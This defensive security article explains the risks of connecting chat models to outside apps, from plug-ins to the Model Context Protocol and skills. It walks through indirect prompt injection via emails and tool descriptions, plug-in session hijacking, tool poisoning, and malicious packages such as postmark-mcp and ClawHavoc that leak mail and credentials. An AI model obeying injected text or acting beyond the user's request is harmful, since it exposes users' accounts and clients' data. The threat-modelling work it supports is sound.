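# Security risks of connecting chat models to outside apps: impersonation, account takeover and malicious code execution

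## How chat models call outside apps and what each party trusts

A chat model is a program that takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot open a mailbox, change a file or look up today's flights. Since March 2023, when OpenAI added plug-ins to ChatGPT, the companies that run chat models have let them call outside services to do such things. An *app* is any such service or program, whether its maker calls it a plug-in, tool, connector, skill or server. The *platform* is the product that runs the model, holds the conversation and makes the calls to apps. Without apps, the model proposes a list of steps and the user carries them out (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*), whereas with apps the software takes the steps itself, using somebody's account or computer.

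The example throughout is a small design firm whose assistant runs on a commercial chat platform. The assistant is connected to the firm's mail, the code repository for the firm's client websites, and a charts app from a company nobody at the firm has dealt with. The firm knows least about the charts app, which holds almost nothing of value, while the mail and the repository are worth stealing.

### One request, from the user's words to the app's answer

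Dana, who works at the firm, types a request for a chart of last month's customer complaints by product.

Before Dana types anything, the platform places text in the model's *context*, the full sequence of text that the model reads before it produces its next words. This text includes a *tool description* for each thing an app can do, in which the app's maker explains what the tool does and when to call it. Dana's request goes after the descriptions, and the model then produces a short structured output with the name of the mail search tool and two parameters, a date range and a search term. The platform reads this output, sends the request to the mail service, and adds the returned messages to the context as more text. The model reads them, counts complaints, and produces a second call, this time to the charts app, with a small table of numbers. The charts app does its work on its own computers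 and returns an image and a caption, which the model uses in its answer to Dana.

The model only writes a request, which the platform then sends over the network, so any check that must hold even when the model errs has to be in the platform or the app. The model also decides how much data to send. A chart needs only nine numbers, but if the charts tool's description calls for "the underlying records", the model may well send the complaints themselves, including names. Once the mail search returns, the model's context contains text written by strangers alongside Dana's request.

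### From the 2023 plug-in to GPT Actions

*LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) documents the first ChatGPT plug-ins. Each plug-in consisted of two files, a manifest and an API specification (an API is the set of requests a program accepts from other programs). The manifest held the plug-in's name, its sign-in method, a link to legal information and two descriptions, one for people and one for the model. The API specification listed the plug-in's web address, its operations and the data each operation expected. For instance, the plug-in of the travel site Kayak had an operation for searching flights, with a parameter for the origin and a note in plain English that an approximate origin would do if the user gave none. Much of the interface was therefore ordinary prose, which a model can interpret too broadly or too narrowly. The two descriptions in Kayak's manifest matched,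 but the format did not require this, so a user could approve a plug-in based on one description while the model followed a different one.

OpenAI's rules required encrypted connections, a confirmation step for requests that might alter a user's data, and the removal of plug-ins that changed. Iqbal and colleagues, who examined 268 plug-ins, thought these rules were insufficient and found signs that OpenAI did not fully enforce them.

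According to Coursera, OpenAI discontinued the plug-ins in April 2024 in favour of custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that a user configures for one purpose. A custom GPT reaches outside services through *actions*, which work in much the same way as plug-ins. The model still decides which API call fits the question and generates the input for it, as OpenAI's *GPT Actions* explains. But the person who builds the GPT now supplies the specification, by pasting it in or importing it from a web address, according to OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs*. The text that guides the model therefore need not come from the operator of the service.

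The builder also chooses among three sign-in options (none, a secret key, or OAuth, explained below) and can mark an operation as consequential, in which case the user must approve it every time. If the builder omits the mark, OpenAI treats requests that fetch data as non-consequential and all others as consequential. This default is sensible for preventing unwanted changes but does little for secrecy, since searching a mailbox also counts as fetching data. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* adds narrower limits. Requests and responses must be text only and under 100,000 characters each, and sign-in must use the same web domain as the service, with exceptions for Google, Microsoft and Adobe.

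OpenAI has also scheduled custom GPTs for retirement. The standard date is 11 December 2026, and some workspaces have until 28 February 2027. Custom actions do not carry over automatically to the replacement plug-ins, so a firm that depends on an action has to build and test a new connection, and should probably review it as a new one.

### The Model Context Protocol

A plug-in or action worked with only one company's product. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, lets any platform find and call any app that follows it. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes it as the de facto standard for this purpose. The protocol's maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month across their main software kits when they announced its July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

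The *MCP server* is the program that offers tools, and the *MCP client* is the part of the platform that connects to it. The client requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description and a schema that specifies the tool's inputs and their types. To use a tool, the client sends the tool's name and the inputs the model chose, and the server returns a result.

In the Model Context Protocol, the running server supplies the list of tools, and that list can change. *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs this exchange, lets a server notify clients that its list has changed, and the client then fetches the new one. The NSA warns that a connected server can often change its capabilities or its access to data without new approval, and that users often never learn of it. Servers may also attach annotations that describe how a tool behaves. The specification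 requires clients to treat these as untrusted unless the server itself is trusted, but this rule does not specify how to establish that a server is trusted.

Each client connects to exactly one server, and the Model Context Protocol architecture makes clients responsible for security boundaries between servers. The firm's charts app and mail app therefore don't communicate directly over the network. However, the platform combines the tools from all its servers into a single registry for the model, as the Model Context Protocol overview explains, and returns every result into the same conversation. The apps are therefore mostly no longer separated when the model chooses its next action. Tool names can also clash, because each name need only be unique within its own server.

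The July 2026 revision removed the opening handshake and the session that followed it. Every request now carries the protocol version and client details, so an app has to check each request using the information sent with it. The revision also tightened the sign-in rules.

### Remote apps, local apps and skills

An MCP server can be *remote*, running on its operator's computers, or *local*, running on the user's. Local servers usually use the *STDIO transport*, in which the platform starts the server as a program on the same machine and exchanges messages with it without using a network.

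A local app is safer for some data because it can work on a file without sending it anywhere. But it is also a program on Dana's laptop, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* cautions that local servers run with the same privileges as the client that starts them. As a remote service, the charts app receives the numbers that the model sends it, but as a local program it can reach whatever the chat client can reach, quite possibly including source code and saved passwords, unless the platform confines it in a *sandbox*. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and secrets a program can reach. Because of this risk, the guidance requires any client with one-click installation to show the full, exact start-up command and get explicit approval before running it.

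Updates are a greater risk with remote servers than with local packages. The operator of a remote server can change its tool descriptions at any time, whereas a local package changes only when the user installs an update. *Why MCP security is different* makes this comparison and adds that the chance to inspect a local update before installing it helps only if someone does so, which few people do.

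A *skill* needs no server. In OpenAI's *Plugin architecture*, it is a folder containing a file of instructions and, if the task needs them, scripts, templates and reference documents. The instructions specify when the model should use a workflow and which steps to follow. Because a skill is meant to direct what the model does, rather than inform its choice of tool as a tool description does, the author of a malicious skill does not need to disguise instructions as anything else.

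The name "plug-in" has returned with a new meaning. ChatGPT gained a directory of MCP-based apps in December 2025, and OpenAI began building plug-ins for Codex, its coding product, the following March, according to the software vendor Alpic; OpenAI later merged the two. A plug-in is now a package that can hold skills, an MCP server or both, and also hooks, which run commands at set points while Codex works. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, installing the package and authorising an account are separate steps, and installation cannot bypass the permissions of the service behind it. This protects Dana's mailbox from a package she has installed without authorising her account, but it offers no protection against a script in the package, which may need no account.

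### How a user lends an account without lending the password

The assistant can search Dana's mail only if the mail service accepts requests that she does not send herself. Dana could give the platform her password, but that would also give it access to everything else the password opens. *OAuth* is the standard that avoids this. Suppose a print shop offers to make an album from pictures that Dana stores online.

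1. **Request.** The shop sends Dana's browser to the photo service. The request identifies the shop, lists the access it wants and gives a web address for her return.
2. **Consent.** Dana signs in at the photo service, which the shop cannot observe, and sees a page that names the shop and the access. She agrees.
3. **Redirect address.** The photo service sends her browser back to the address in the request. It should first check that the shop registered this address in advance, since whoever controls the address receives what comes next.
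4. **One-time code.** The browser arrives with a short-lived code. The code cannot fetch any pictures.
5. **Access token.** The shop sends the code straight to the photo service and gets an *access token* in return. In its common form, the bearer token, this credential works for whoever holds it.
6. **Scope.** The shop attaches the token to each request for a picture. The token's *scope* lists the actions it permits, here reading photos and nothing else, and the photo service refuses the rest.

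Dana links her mailbox in the same way, with the chat platform in the shop's place and the mail service in the photo service's. OpenAI's *Authentication* describes the details for ChatGPT. The process starts when the user first invokes a tool that needs an account. ChatGPT binds the one-time code to a secret of its own, so a thief who intercepts the code cannot redeem it. It also names the app the token is for, so the app can recognise a token meant for some other service. OpenAI tells app developers to assume that every incoming token is untrusted and to verify its signature, issuer, intended recipient, expiry and scope themselves.

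OAuth determines whether the platform may act for Dana at this service and within which limits, but not whether she wanted a particular action. Once she has agreed that the assistant may send mail, her token works equally well for messages she dictated and messages she never asked for.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

That gap matters because text written by other people can change what the model does. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, define *prompt injection* as causing a model or application to treat attacker-controlled content as instructions. It is *indirect* when the attacker places the instructions in outside material, such as an email, a web page, a code repository or the result of a tool call, and the application adds them to the model's context. They distinguish it from jailbreaking,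 which usually means getting a model to break its safety policies. A prompt injection can succeed without breaking any such policy. For example, an attacker could get Dana's assistant to send an email, which would be acceptable if Dana had asked for it.

Computer security has long called a program in this position a "confused deputy." Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in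 that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

The compiler used its own right to access that file on behalf of a user who had no such right. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the permission on its home directory, with no way to specify which one to use for a given file. A *confused deputy* is a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks it.

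Hardy considered having the compiler refuse to write to the billing file by name, but other files in the directory were sensitive too. Refusing the whole directory would have blocked some users who had legitimate reasons to write there. The engineers let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, references that both identify a file and grant permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could only give one they already had.

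The paper notes that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when someone gave the compiler an extra permission. The same can happen at the small firm. An assistant that can only read mail and answer Dana has few ways to do damage if a customer's message misleads it. Once the repository is connected, the same message can lead the assistant to change a client's website, even though the mail connection is unchanged.

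The chat model is in some respects a worse deputy than the compiler. Hardy's compiler treated the file name its user supplied as a file name, never as an order to do something else. A model has no such fixed division between data and instructions, because descriptions, requests and results all reach it as one stream of text. Platforms label the parts, but the labels are just more input, and no mechanism outside the model forces it to treat a customer's email purely as data. The compiler failed every time, whereas models often disregard instructions in the wrong place, but that is weak protection against a sender who can keep writing new messages.

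An MCP server can also become a confused deputy, as the model can, if it holds one powerful credential, acts for many users, and fails to identify which of them made a request. The Model Context Protocol guidance applies Hardy's term to servers that connect many clients to another company's service.

### Impersonation, account takeover and remote code execution

In *impersonation*, an attacker can pose as a trusted app or platform to the user or the model, for example with a second charts app that has the same name and a similar icon, or with a fake sign-in page. The Model Context Protocol specification warns that two servers may share a name and that clients should not rely on it to tell them apart. An attacker can also pose as the user or the platform to the app, by presenting Dana's stolen token or by sending requests that purport to come from ChatGPT. These attacks need different defences,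 because reviewing apps before admission doesn't stop someone from using a stolen token, and checking tokens doesn't stop a counterfeit charts app.

*Account takeover* means gaining the power to act as someone else on a service they use. An attacker can do this without the password by obtaining an access token. A token for Dana's mailbox would let the attacker do everything its scope permits until it expires or the mail service revokes it. If the scope covers reading mail, that may include reading the password-reset messages for her other accounts.

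*Remote code execution* means making someone else's machine run a program of the attacker's choosing. Local apps, hooks and skills with scripts are particularly exposed to this because they normally run programs, so an attacker only needs to influence which program runs or what input it receives. The machine may be Dana's laptop or a computer belonging to the platform or the app.

One harm can lead to another. An app that impersonates a real charts app runs its code as soon as Dana starts it on her laptop, and it may then take over any account whose credentials it finds there.

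### What each party takes on trust

Iqbal and colleagues assumed in their analysis that no trust exists between users, platforms and plug-ins, partly because strangers write the plug-ins and partly because a platform cannot control what third parties do with the data they receive. Products cannot work quite that way, because everyone involved relies on something they cannot see.

Dana trusts that the name on the screen belongs to the company she has in mind, and that the platform shows her what it is about to send. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to deny any call and see its inputs beforehand, and it does not prescribe an interface. Whoever approves apps for the firm may also rely on a badge. OpenAI reviews its "Verified" plug-ins for quality, reliability and usefulness, but states that the badge does not replace an organisation's own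 privacy, security or vendor review.

The model has only the text it is given. It cannot inspect the charts app's code to check the app's description, or confirm a complaint with the customer who made it.

The platform can verify the address it is calling and check whether inputs and results have the expected form. It trusts a remote app to behave as described and not to share the data it receives.

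The app can verify much about the caller if its developer implements the checks. ChatGPT presents a certificate that identifies it as the client, and OpenAI recommends using that alongside OAuth, which identifies the user. But authorisation is optional in MCP, and the NSA reports that many implementations omit authentication entirely. *Why MCP security is different* points out that a server without authentication cannot tell which user a request comes from. Even an app that makes every check receives only the call, not the conversation behind it. If the repository receives a valid token and a well-formed request to change a client's website, nothing in the request shows whether Dana asked for the change or a sentence in a customer's email prompted it.

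## Listing the attacks before connecting an app

When a chat model is connected to an outside app, no party can see enough of the others to protect itself alone. Whoever approves the connection therefore has to work out beforehand how each party could harm the others. Security engineers call this *threat modelling*. It produces a ranked list of attacks and, for each one, a decision about how to prevent it or limit the damage.

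### From parties to a ranked list

The list starts with the parties, which for the design firm are Dana, the chat platform, the mail service, the repository and the charts app. Iqbal and colleagues also assumed that an outsider could break into any party and act in its place, so most hackers don't need a separate entry. MCP systems may need a finer division. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) uses five components: the platform's software, the model, the server, the outside data stores and the service that issues access tokens. The token service is easy to forget because few people think of a sign-in service as an app.

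The next step is to take the parties in pairs and ask what each could do to the other. In *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) ask at each layer what an adversary could control, inject, forge or exhaust. The charts app controls its own description, so it can word it to make the model more likely to choose the app. It can also put any text in a caption, request more data than a chart needs, or stop responding. A common checklist for this step is STRIDE, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

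The next step is to group the answers by what the attacker wants. Someone who wants Dana's mailbox could set up a fake sign-in page, publish a copycat app, or break into a legitimate app that already holds her token. In an ungrouped list these look like unrelated problems, and a firm that has fixed one may not notice that the mailbox is still exposed.

The last step is to rank the attacks. *Exposed by Design* (2026), an assessment of MCP servers reachable from the internet, ranks its ten classes of flaw by how easily an attacker can exploit them and how much harm could follow. A small firm can rate each attack "high" or "low" on both measures, since it has no data for anything more exact.

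### What 268 plug-ins could do

Iqbal and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to the ChatGPT plug-in store. They began with attacks known from the web, phones and smart-home devices, kept those that plug-ins, users or the platform could carry out, and added others by considering what each party could do. They then read the manifests and specifications of 268 plug-ins from 6 June 2023, along with a few later ones. When a plug-in looked capable of an attack on the list, they installed it and tried the relevant feature. As they went, they added attacks they had not foreseen and corrected those that proved infeasible.

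They arranged the results under three pairs of parties: plug-in and user, plug-in and platform, and plug-in and plug-in.

Most of the risky capabilities involved interactions between plug-ins and users. The researchers counted 27 plug-ins, about one in ten, with a capability that could help someone hijack a user's account on another service, and 2 with a capability that could help someone hijack a user's machine. More plug-ins had capabilities that could help someone harvest data (35) or manipulate users (37), including through harmful or false recommendations.

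Two plug-ins that managed users' servers, AutoInfra1 and ChatSSHPlug, put those servers at risk of takeover. AutoInfra1 asked users to add its key to the list of keys their server accepts and then share the server's address. ChatSSHPlug asked for a password or private key. Neither offered a way to grant limited access, so the developer, or anyone who broke into the developer's systems, could have logged in and taken full control. The researchers proposed that platforms support such work without requiring users to hand over these credentials, for instance through OAuth.

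The store also listed a plug-in called Upskillr twice. The two entries had the same code but different developers, one at Upskillr's own site and the other at a site with an unrelated name. A user who picked the wrong entry could have sent data to a stranger. The unrelated developer's service did not respond during the test, and the researchers could not establish whether the developer had any malicious intent. They also found duplicate entries for a plug-in called Scraper. A store can easily remove exact copies, but the researchers expected look-alikes to be much harder to catch.

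Some of the data problems would be easy to miss in a review. The description of Magic, a travel plug-in, said that the model did not need to ask for names or email addresses. But when the researchers had already given ChatGPT such details earlier in the conversation, it passed them to Magic anyway. The instruction applied only to asking for details and did not stop the model from sharing those it already had.

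Six plug-ins could attack the platform by hijacking the session, which means changing how the model behaved for the rest of a conversation. AMZPRO, a plug-in for writing Amazon product descriptions, instructed the model to reply in English. When it was enabled, ChatGPT replied in English to a user writing in another language, even though the user never called the plug-in. The effect was harmless, but nothing confined a plug-in's instructions to its own tasks, and the researchers called for platforms to isolate them.

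Twelve plug-ins could divert requests meant for a competitor, 14 could capture a whole topic, and 2 could influence what the model sent to another plug-in. Lexi Shopper mentioned Amazon in its description, and ChatGPT sent it shopping requests even from a user who had asked for no third-party service. Expedia's description covered every travel question, and ChatGPT chose Expedia without asking, although the researchers had installed two other travel plug-ins.

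None of these figures is a count of malicious plug-ins. A plug-in that manages servers needs some access to them, and a plug-in that exports conversations has to receive them. The researchers say the risks may come from bugs, poor practice, badly defined interfaces, limits of the platform or malice. The counts may also be too low, because a manifest does not show what a developer does with data after receiving it. The researchers also list misuse of plug-in data by the platform itself as an attack, but they give no count for it, and outsiders could not easily tell whether it was happening.

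OpenAI thanked the researchers and replied that the issues did not pose a security risk to its platform. The researchers answered that the issues put users, plug-ins and the platform at risk and that OpenAI should take them seriously. Part of this disagreement may be about whose risk counts, since a plug-in that collects server passwords can seriously harm a user without compromising OpenAI's computers. That does not explain the disagreement over session hijacking, which changes the behaviour of OpenAI's own product. The researchers also learned that at least one plug-in vendor had reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, and that OpenAI had not fixed it.

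### Custom GPTs, the OWASP list and the NSA guidance

Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Threat Modeling of LLM Applications*, studied the custom GPTs that replaced plug-ins. They considered cases where the GPT (or its developer), the user, or both were malicious. For each case, they examined five channels an attack could use, which were conversation, files, network, commands and sign-in. They identified 26 attack vectors and fully or partly validated 19 in real settings. They left others untested to avoid disturbing the live system.

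Several of the weaknesses came from how the platform displayed web requests and stored files. ChatGPT showed only the domain of a site that a GPT was contacting, so a user could not tell a trusted company's page from a stranger's page on the same domain. It also kept a GPT's files and its users' files in one virtual environment, where each side could access the other's. Tao and colleagues recommend making internet requests visible to users, separating the two sets of data, and letting users decide which actions a GPT may take in their accounts.

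The best-known list for MCP comes from OWASP, a foundation that ranks software risks. Its MCP Top 10 is still a draft in beta release and pilot testing, the third of five phases. Microsoft treats the list as version 0.1 in *OWASP MCP Top 10*, which maps the company's governance toolkit to it.

Krakauer and Schaad (2026), in *Where Does MCP Security End?*, worked out whether each of the ten entries is best fixed in the server or at a gateway (a checkpoint between servers and the platforms that call them), or can be fixed only by changing the protocol. They have high confidence in a control if a developer can prove by testing that it works and an attacker cannot get round it without finding a bug. The last column of the table gives their answers.

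| OWASP entry | What goes wrong | Best place for a fix, and confidence in it |
|---|---|---|
| MCP01 Token mismanagement and secret exposure | Credentials end up in code, logs or the model's memory | Server, high |
| MCP02 Privilege escalation via scope creep | Permissions grow beyond what the task needs | Server, high |
| MCP03 Tool poisoning | A compromised tool or its output misleads the model | Protocol, low |
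| MCP04 Supply chain attacks and dependency tampering | A component inside the app carries hostile code | Server, medium |
| MCP05 Command injection and execution | The assistant builds a system command from untrusted text | Server, medium |
| MCP06 Prompt injection via contextual payloads | The model obeys text from an outside source | Protocol, low |
| MCP07 Insufficient authentication and authorisation | The app fails to check who is calling or what they may do | Server, high |
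| MCP08 Lack of audit and telemetry | Nobody can reconstruct what happened | Gateway, medium |
| MCP09 Shadow MCP servers | Staff run servers that nobody approved | Gateway, medium |
| MCP10 Context injection and over-sharing | Data from one task or user reaches another | Protocol, low |

All three ratings are low because the model reads data and instructions as one stream. Krakauer and Schaad checked their scheme against a commercial file-transfer server. Its developers had tried to label outside content with its origin, but this failed because nothing in MCP carries or recognises such labels. They also chose not to mask sensitive fields, because masking would have broken functions that users needed. This is one case, and an author took part in the project, so it illustrates the ratings more than it tests them. The scheme also covers only what a server's developer can do. A platform can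 still refuse a call or ask Dana to confirm it, so "protocol" does not necessarily mean "hopeless" for a firm.

The NSA's guidance of May 2026 is for organisations that already run MCP or plan to. It sets out eight concerns:

- weak access control
- unsafe handling of structured messages
- poor approval workflows
- loose management of tokens and sessions
- misconfiguration
- inconsistent behaviour between implementations
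- missing audit logs
- denial of service

In the misconfiguration example, a developer sets up a server without restrictions to report the weather, and someone later uses it for sensitive data about people at a location. The setup was reasonable for weather reports, but nobody reviewed it before the new use. The agency also cites published demonstrations with WhatsApp and GitHub servers, and a flaw in the testing tool MCP Inspector.

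Some of its nine recommendations concern what to install and where. Organisations should prefer maintained projects, since developers have abandoned many popular servers, and should keep tools for public data apart from tools for sensitive data. While the system runs, they should validate every input, sandbox every tool, sign messages and give them an expiry time, and treat each tool's output as untrusted before passing it on. They should also log every call with its parameters and the identities involved, track and patch known flaws, and scan the network for unapproved servers. The agency also advises routing outgoing traffic through a filter that permits only specified destinations, which would limit a leak even if the other measures failed.

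The guidance predates the July 2026 revision of MCP, which removed protocol sessions. Its warnings about stolen tokens still apply to every deployment, but those about hijacked sessions apply mainly to older ones.

### Where the lists agree and what each leaves out

The plug-in study, the custom GPT study, the OWASP list and the NSA guidance all include misused credentials, excessive permissions and malicious code execution. Their agreement carries some weight because they cover different products and used different methods. All but the custom GPT study also list text that the model mistakes for instructions as a major danger.

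The custom GPT study covers only two parties, so it leaves out attacks by one app on another. The plug-in study includes those attacks, but plug-ins ran on their developers' servers, so it has little on programs that a platform starts on the user's own machine. It also leaves out people like the firm's customers. A customer who emails Dana is not a user, plug-in or platform, but can get text to the model without breaking into anything. A firm that uses the three pairs should add a line for anyone whose text the assistant will read.

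Krakauer and Schaad point out that OWASP's MCP list has no entry for denial of service, which the NSA and the plug-in study both include. The list also has no separate entry for apps that mislead their users, the largest group in the plug-in study. Neither OWASP nor the NSA considers attacks by a platform on an app, such as logging the app's data for the platform's own use.

The codes can also mislead because different lists give them different meanings. OWASP uses "MCP01" for exposed credentials, *Exposed by Design* uses it for an attack through the language of tools, and Shen and colleagues' catalogue uses "MCP-01" for a false identity. A review should always name the list along with the code.

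### Ranking the firm's attacks

Evidence for the ranking depends heavily on what people record. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started from 119 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws and confirmed 24 as MCP vulnerabilities by February 2026. Most were critical or high in severity, and the main types were command injection, remote code execution and path traversal, in which a program reads or writes files outside its permitted folder. Because the catalogue records bugs, it would tend to leave out tokens that permit too much, since someone usually chose those permissions when linking an account. A firm that relied on these figures alone would worry first about badly written servers.

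OWASP (2026) used incidents instead for a separate, broader list, its Top 10 for applications built on language models. According to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, a community vote counted for 75% of the ranking and incident data for 25%, with 6,639 incidents detailed enough to classify. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have dropped out of the top ten on incident data alone. OWASP attributes this to defences that now stop many attempts. Another possibility is that incident reports describe what leaked but not the text that led the model to leak it.

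*Excessive agency*, which means giving a model more power than its task needs, rose from sixth place to third. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. Whichever explanation of the prompt injection figures is right, this risk is a sensible place for the firm to start, because a successful injection does less damage when the model has fewer permissions.

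For the firm, the list might look like this.

| Party | Goal | Harm | Decision that deals with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of a copycat charts app | Pass as the real app | Complaints and customer names go to a stranger | Which apps to admit, and from whom |
| Thief who interferes with account linking | Obtain a token for Dana's mailbox | The thief reads client mail and resets other passwords | How to link accounts, and with what scope |
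| Outsider posing as the chat platform | Get the repository to accept a false request | A client's website changes | How an app checks its callers |
| Customer who writes an email | Make the assistant obey the email | The assistant alters a website or sends out private mail | What text from one app may trigger in another |
| Author of a hostile local app | Run a program on Dana's laptop | Source code and saved passwords leak | Where code runs, and what it can reach |
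| Former contractor | Keep using an old connection | Access continues after the job ends | When to review and revoke access |

The customer's email probably belongs at the top. Anyone with the firm's address can send one for free, and the worst result harms a client. The hostile local app comes close behind, because although Dana has to install something first, one success could expose every account whose password is on the laptop. If the firm uses the charts app only as a remote service, it removes this serious risk without buying anything and can delete the row.

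Writing out every row also makes it harder to consider only the convenient ones. *MCP-DPT* (2026) compared published defences with known attacks and found that the defences were concentrated around tools, with less protection for the platform's coordination of apps, the transport that carries messages, and the registries that list servers. The paper attributes this to developers often putting defences where they are easiest to build.

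### How exposure grows with the number of apps

Each new app also raises the chance that attackers compromise at least one of them. For illustration, this example assumes that each app has a 2% chance of compromise in a year, independent of the others. The chance that five apps all get through the year safely is then 0.98⁵, or about 0.904, so the chance that attackers compromise at least one is about 9.6%. With ten apps it is about 18%, and with twenty about 33%. For *n* apps with a yearly chance *p* each, the formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

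Real apps do not fail independently. If all five use the same faulty library, an attacker may compromise them together. Assuming each app still has a 2% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is then lower than 9.6%, but a bad year is much worse because several apps can fail at once.

Because the apps share one conversation, a compromised app may also reach data or powers that belong to another. The NSA warns of this risk too. Sharing a conversation does not change the chance of a first compromise, but it makes one more damaging. Five apps give 20 routes from one app to another, counting each direction separately, and a sixth adds 10 more. The charts app adds as many routes as the mailbox does, so the firm should disconnect it if Dana stops making charts.

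## Choosing which apps to admit when an app may not be what it claims

The firm first has to decide which apps to connect. Nearly everything Dana can see before she installs an app comes from its publisher, including the name, icon, description and often the link to the source code. An impostor can fill in these fields as easily as a genuine company can. The impostor has to deceive both Dana, who chooses an app once from a store page, and the model, which selects from the installed apps at every request.

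### Four ways to pass for something else

The simplest way to impersonate an app is to copy its name or brand, as the duplicate Upskillr listing did in the plug-in store, whatever its developer intended. In a clearer case, someone published a package called mcp-server-postgres in June 2026 on npm, the main public store for JavaScript packages. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws and harmful packages, it posed as the official MCP server for the Postgres database. The official package's name starts with a publisher prefix, which the impostor's name lacked. Installing the impostor sent out the name of the user's computer.

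An app can also claim another app's function or topic so that the model picks it. This is harder to police than a lookalike web address. An address is a short string with one owner, so software can count how many characters differ between a new address and a bank's, and the bank can complain about the imitation. A description such as "makes charts from business data" has no owner and may be as true of the impostor as of the genuine app, and a publisher can keep rewording it. Whether a given wording gets an app chosen also depends on the model and on the other installed apps, which a store reviewer cannot see.

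Code scanners offer little help in vetting app descriptions. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, point out that descriptions are plain text, which static analysis (examining code without running it) does not cover. An attacker can get past filters for suspicious text by rewriting a description until it is accepted. Some descriptions also capture a topic just by being broad, like that of Expedia's 2023 plug-in, and contain nothing suspicious.

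Two tools in one assistant can also have the same name. If the mail app and the charts app both offer a tool called "search", the platform has to work out which one the model is calling. The NSA reports that some platforms automatically look up tool names in public registries or among local programs, and that attackers have used matching names to make platforms load their code. These platforms lacked a unique identifier for each tool. A platform can create one by combining the tool's name with an identifier that the platform assigns to the server. The server's name isn't enough because two servers may share it.

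Finally, an app can behave well until someone approves it and then change, as a malicious server did in a demonstration against WhatsApp users. Even a careful review may therefore not cover the version now in use.

### postmark-mcp

In the best-known public case, a package called postmark-mcp appeared on npm in September 2025. It let an assistant send mail through Postmark, an email delivery service. The security company Koi, which detected the problem, found that the publisher had copied the code from Postmark's genuine repository and released it under the same name. Koi counted fifteen versions that worked as advertised before version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to the publisher. The assistant still reported each message as sent, so users had no obvious sign of trouble.

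Koi describes a tool that users came to trust before it turned malicious, but the release dates suggest that it had little time to earn that trust. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) puts the first release on 15 September and the last on 17 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the harmful version to 17 September. The harmless releases therefore covered about two days. A publisher can produce a long list of versions in an afternoon, so a list that looks like a track record may not be one.

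The number of victims is uncertain. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that about 300 organisations were using the package, together sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. ThaiCERT gives a total of about 1,643 downloads. Download counts include automated copies and downloads by people who never ran the program, so the number of victims may be much smaller than either count.

npm did not verify that the publisher represented Postmark, and users accepted new versions without reading what had changed. Researching the publisher's background would probably not have helped, since Koi found a software engineer with a real name and a history of legitimate projects. Checking whether Postmark itself recommended the package would have been more useful. Postmark says it had never published its MCP server on npm, so a developer who searched there would have found no genuine package to compare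 with the copy.

Koi contacted the publisher, who then deleted the package from npm by 25 September. Copies already installed kept sending out mail until users removed them. Users also had to replace any passwords or keys in those emails. Snyk found 31 other packages from the same publisher and advised users to consider removing those too.

### ClawHavoc

The ClawHavoc campaign relied on many malicious skills rather than one convincing copy. It targeted ClawHub, a marketplace of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines. Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and classified 341, or about 12%, as malicious. Of these, 335 appeared to belong to ClawHavoc. The company used an OpenClaw assistant for the audit, and a researcher validated every finding.

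Most of the skills had professional-looking documentation that told users to first install another program, which was the malware. On Macs it stole saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The skills covered popular subjects such as video summaries and share prices, and 29 had names close to ClawHub's own. Another 17 offered to connect the assistant to Google's mail, calendar and documents, which a small firm might well want.

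Six skills worked differently. Two hid harmful code inside a working search function, where a reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed it. A third posed as a weather tool and sent out the assistant's stored credentials.

By 16 February 2026, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The count had more than doubled, although the share had fallen to under 8%. Other totals are higher. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts the campaign at over 1,000 skills, and VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* attributes the 1,184 to 12 accounts, one of which published 677. The teams probably counted over different periods and by different rules. The campaign clearly existed, since Antiy's *ClawHavoc* describes the same mass uploads and Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research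 team, cites separate findings by Bitdefender and Trend Micro.

ClawHub let any GitHub account more than a week old publish skills, according to VPN Central. Secure Blink reports that OpenClaw's creator responded by adding a way for users to report skills, which helps only after someone notices the harm. Koi argues that manual review cannot keep up once a marketplace holds thousands of skills. But if a dozen accounts were behind most of the malicious skills, checking publishers would have been far less work than checking skills, at least until the attackers opened more accounts.

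### What the registries check, and how often listings change

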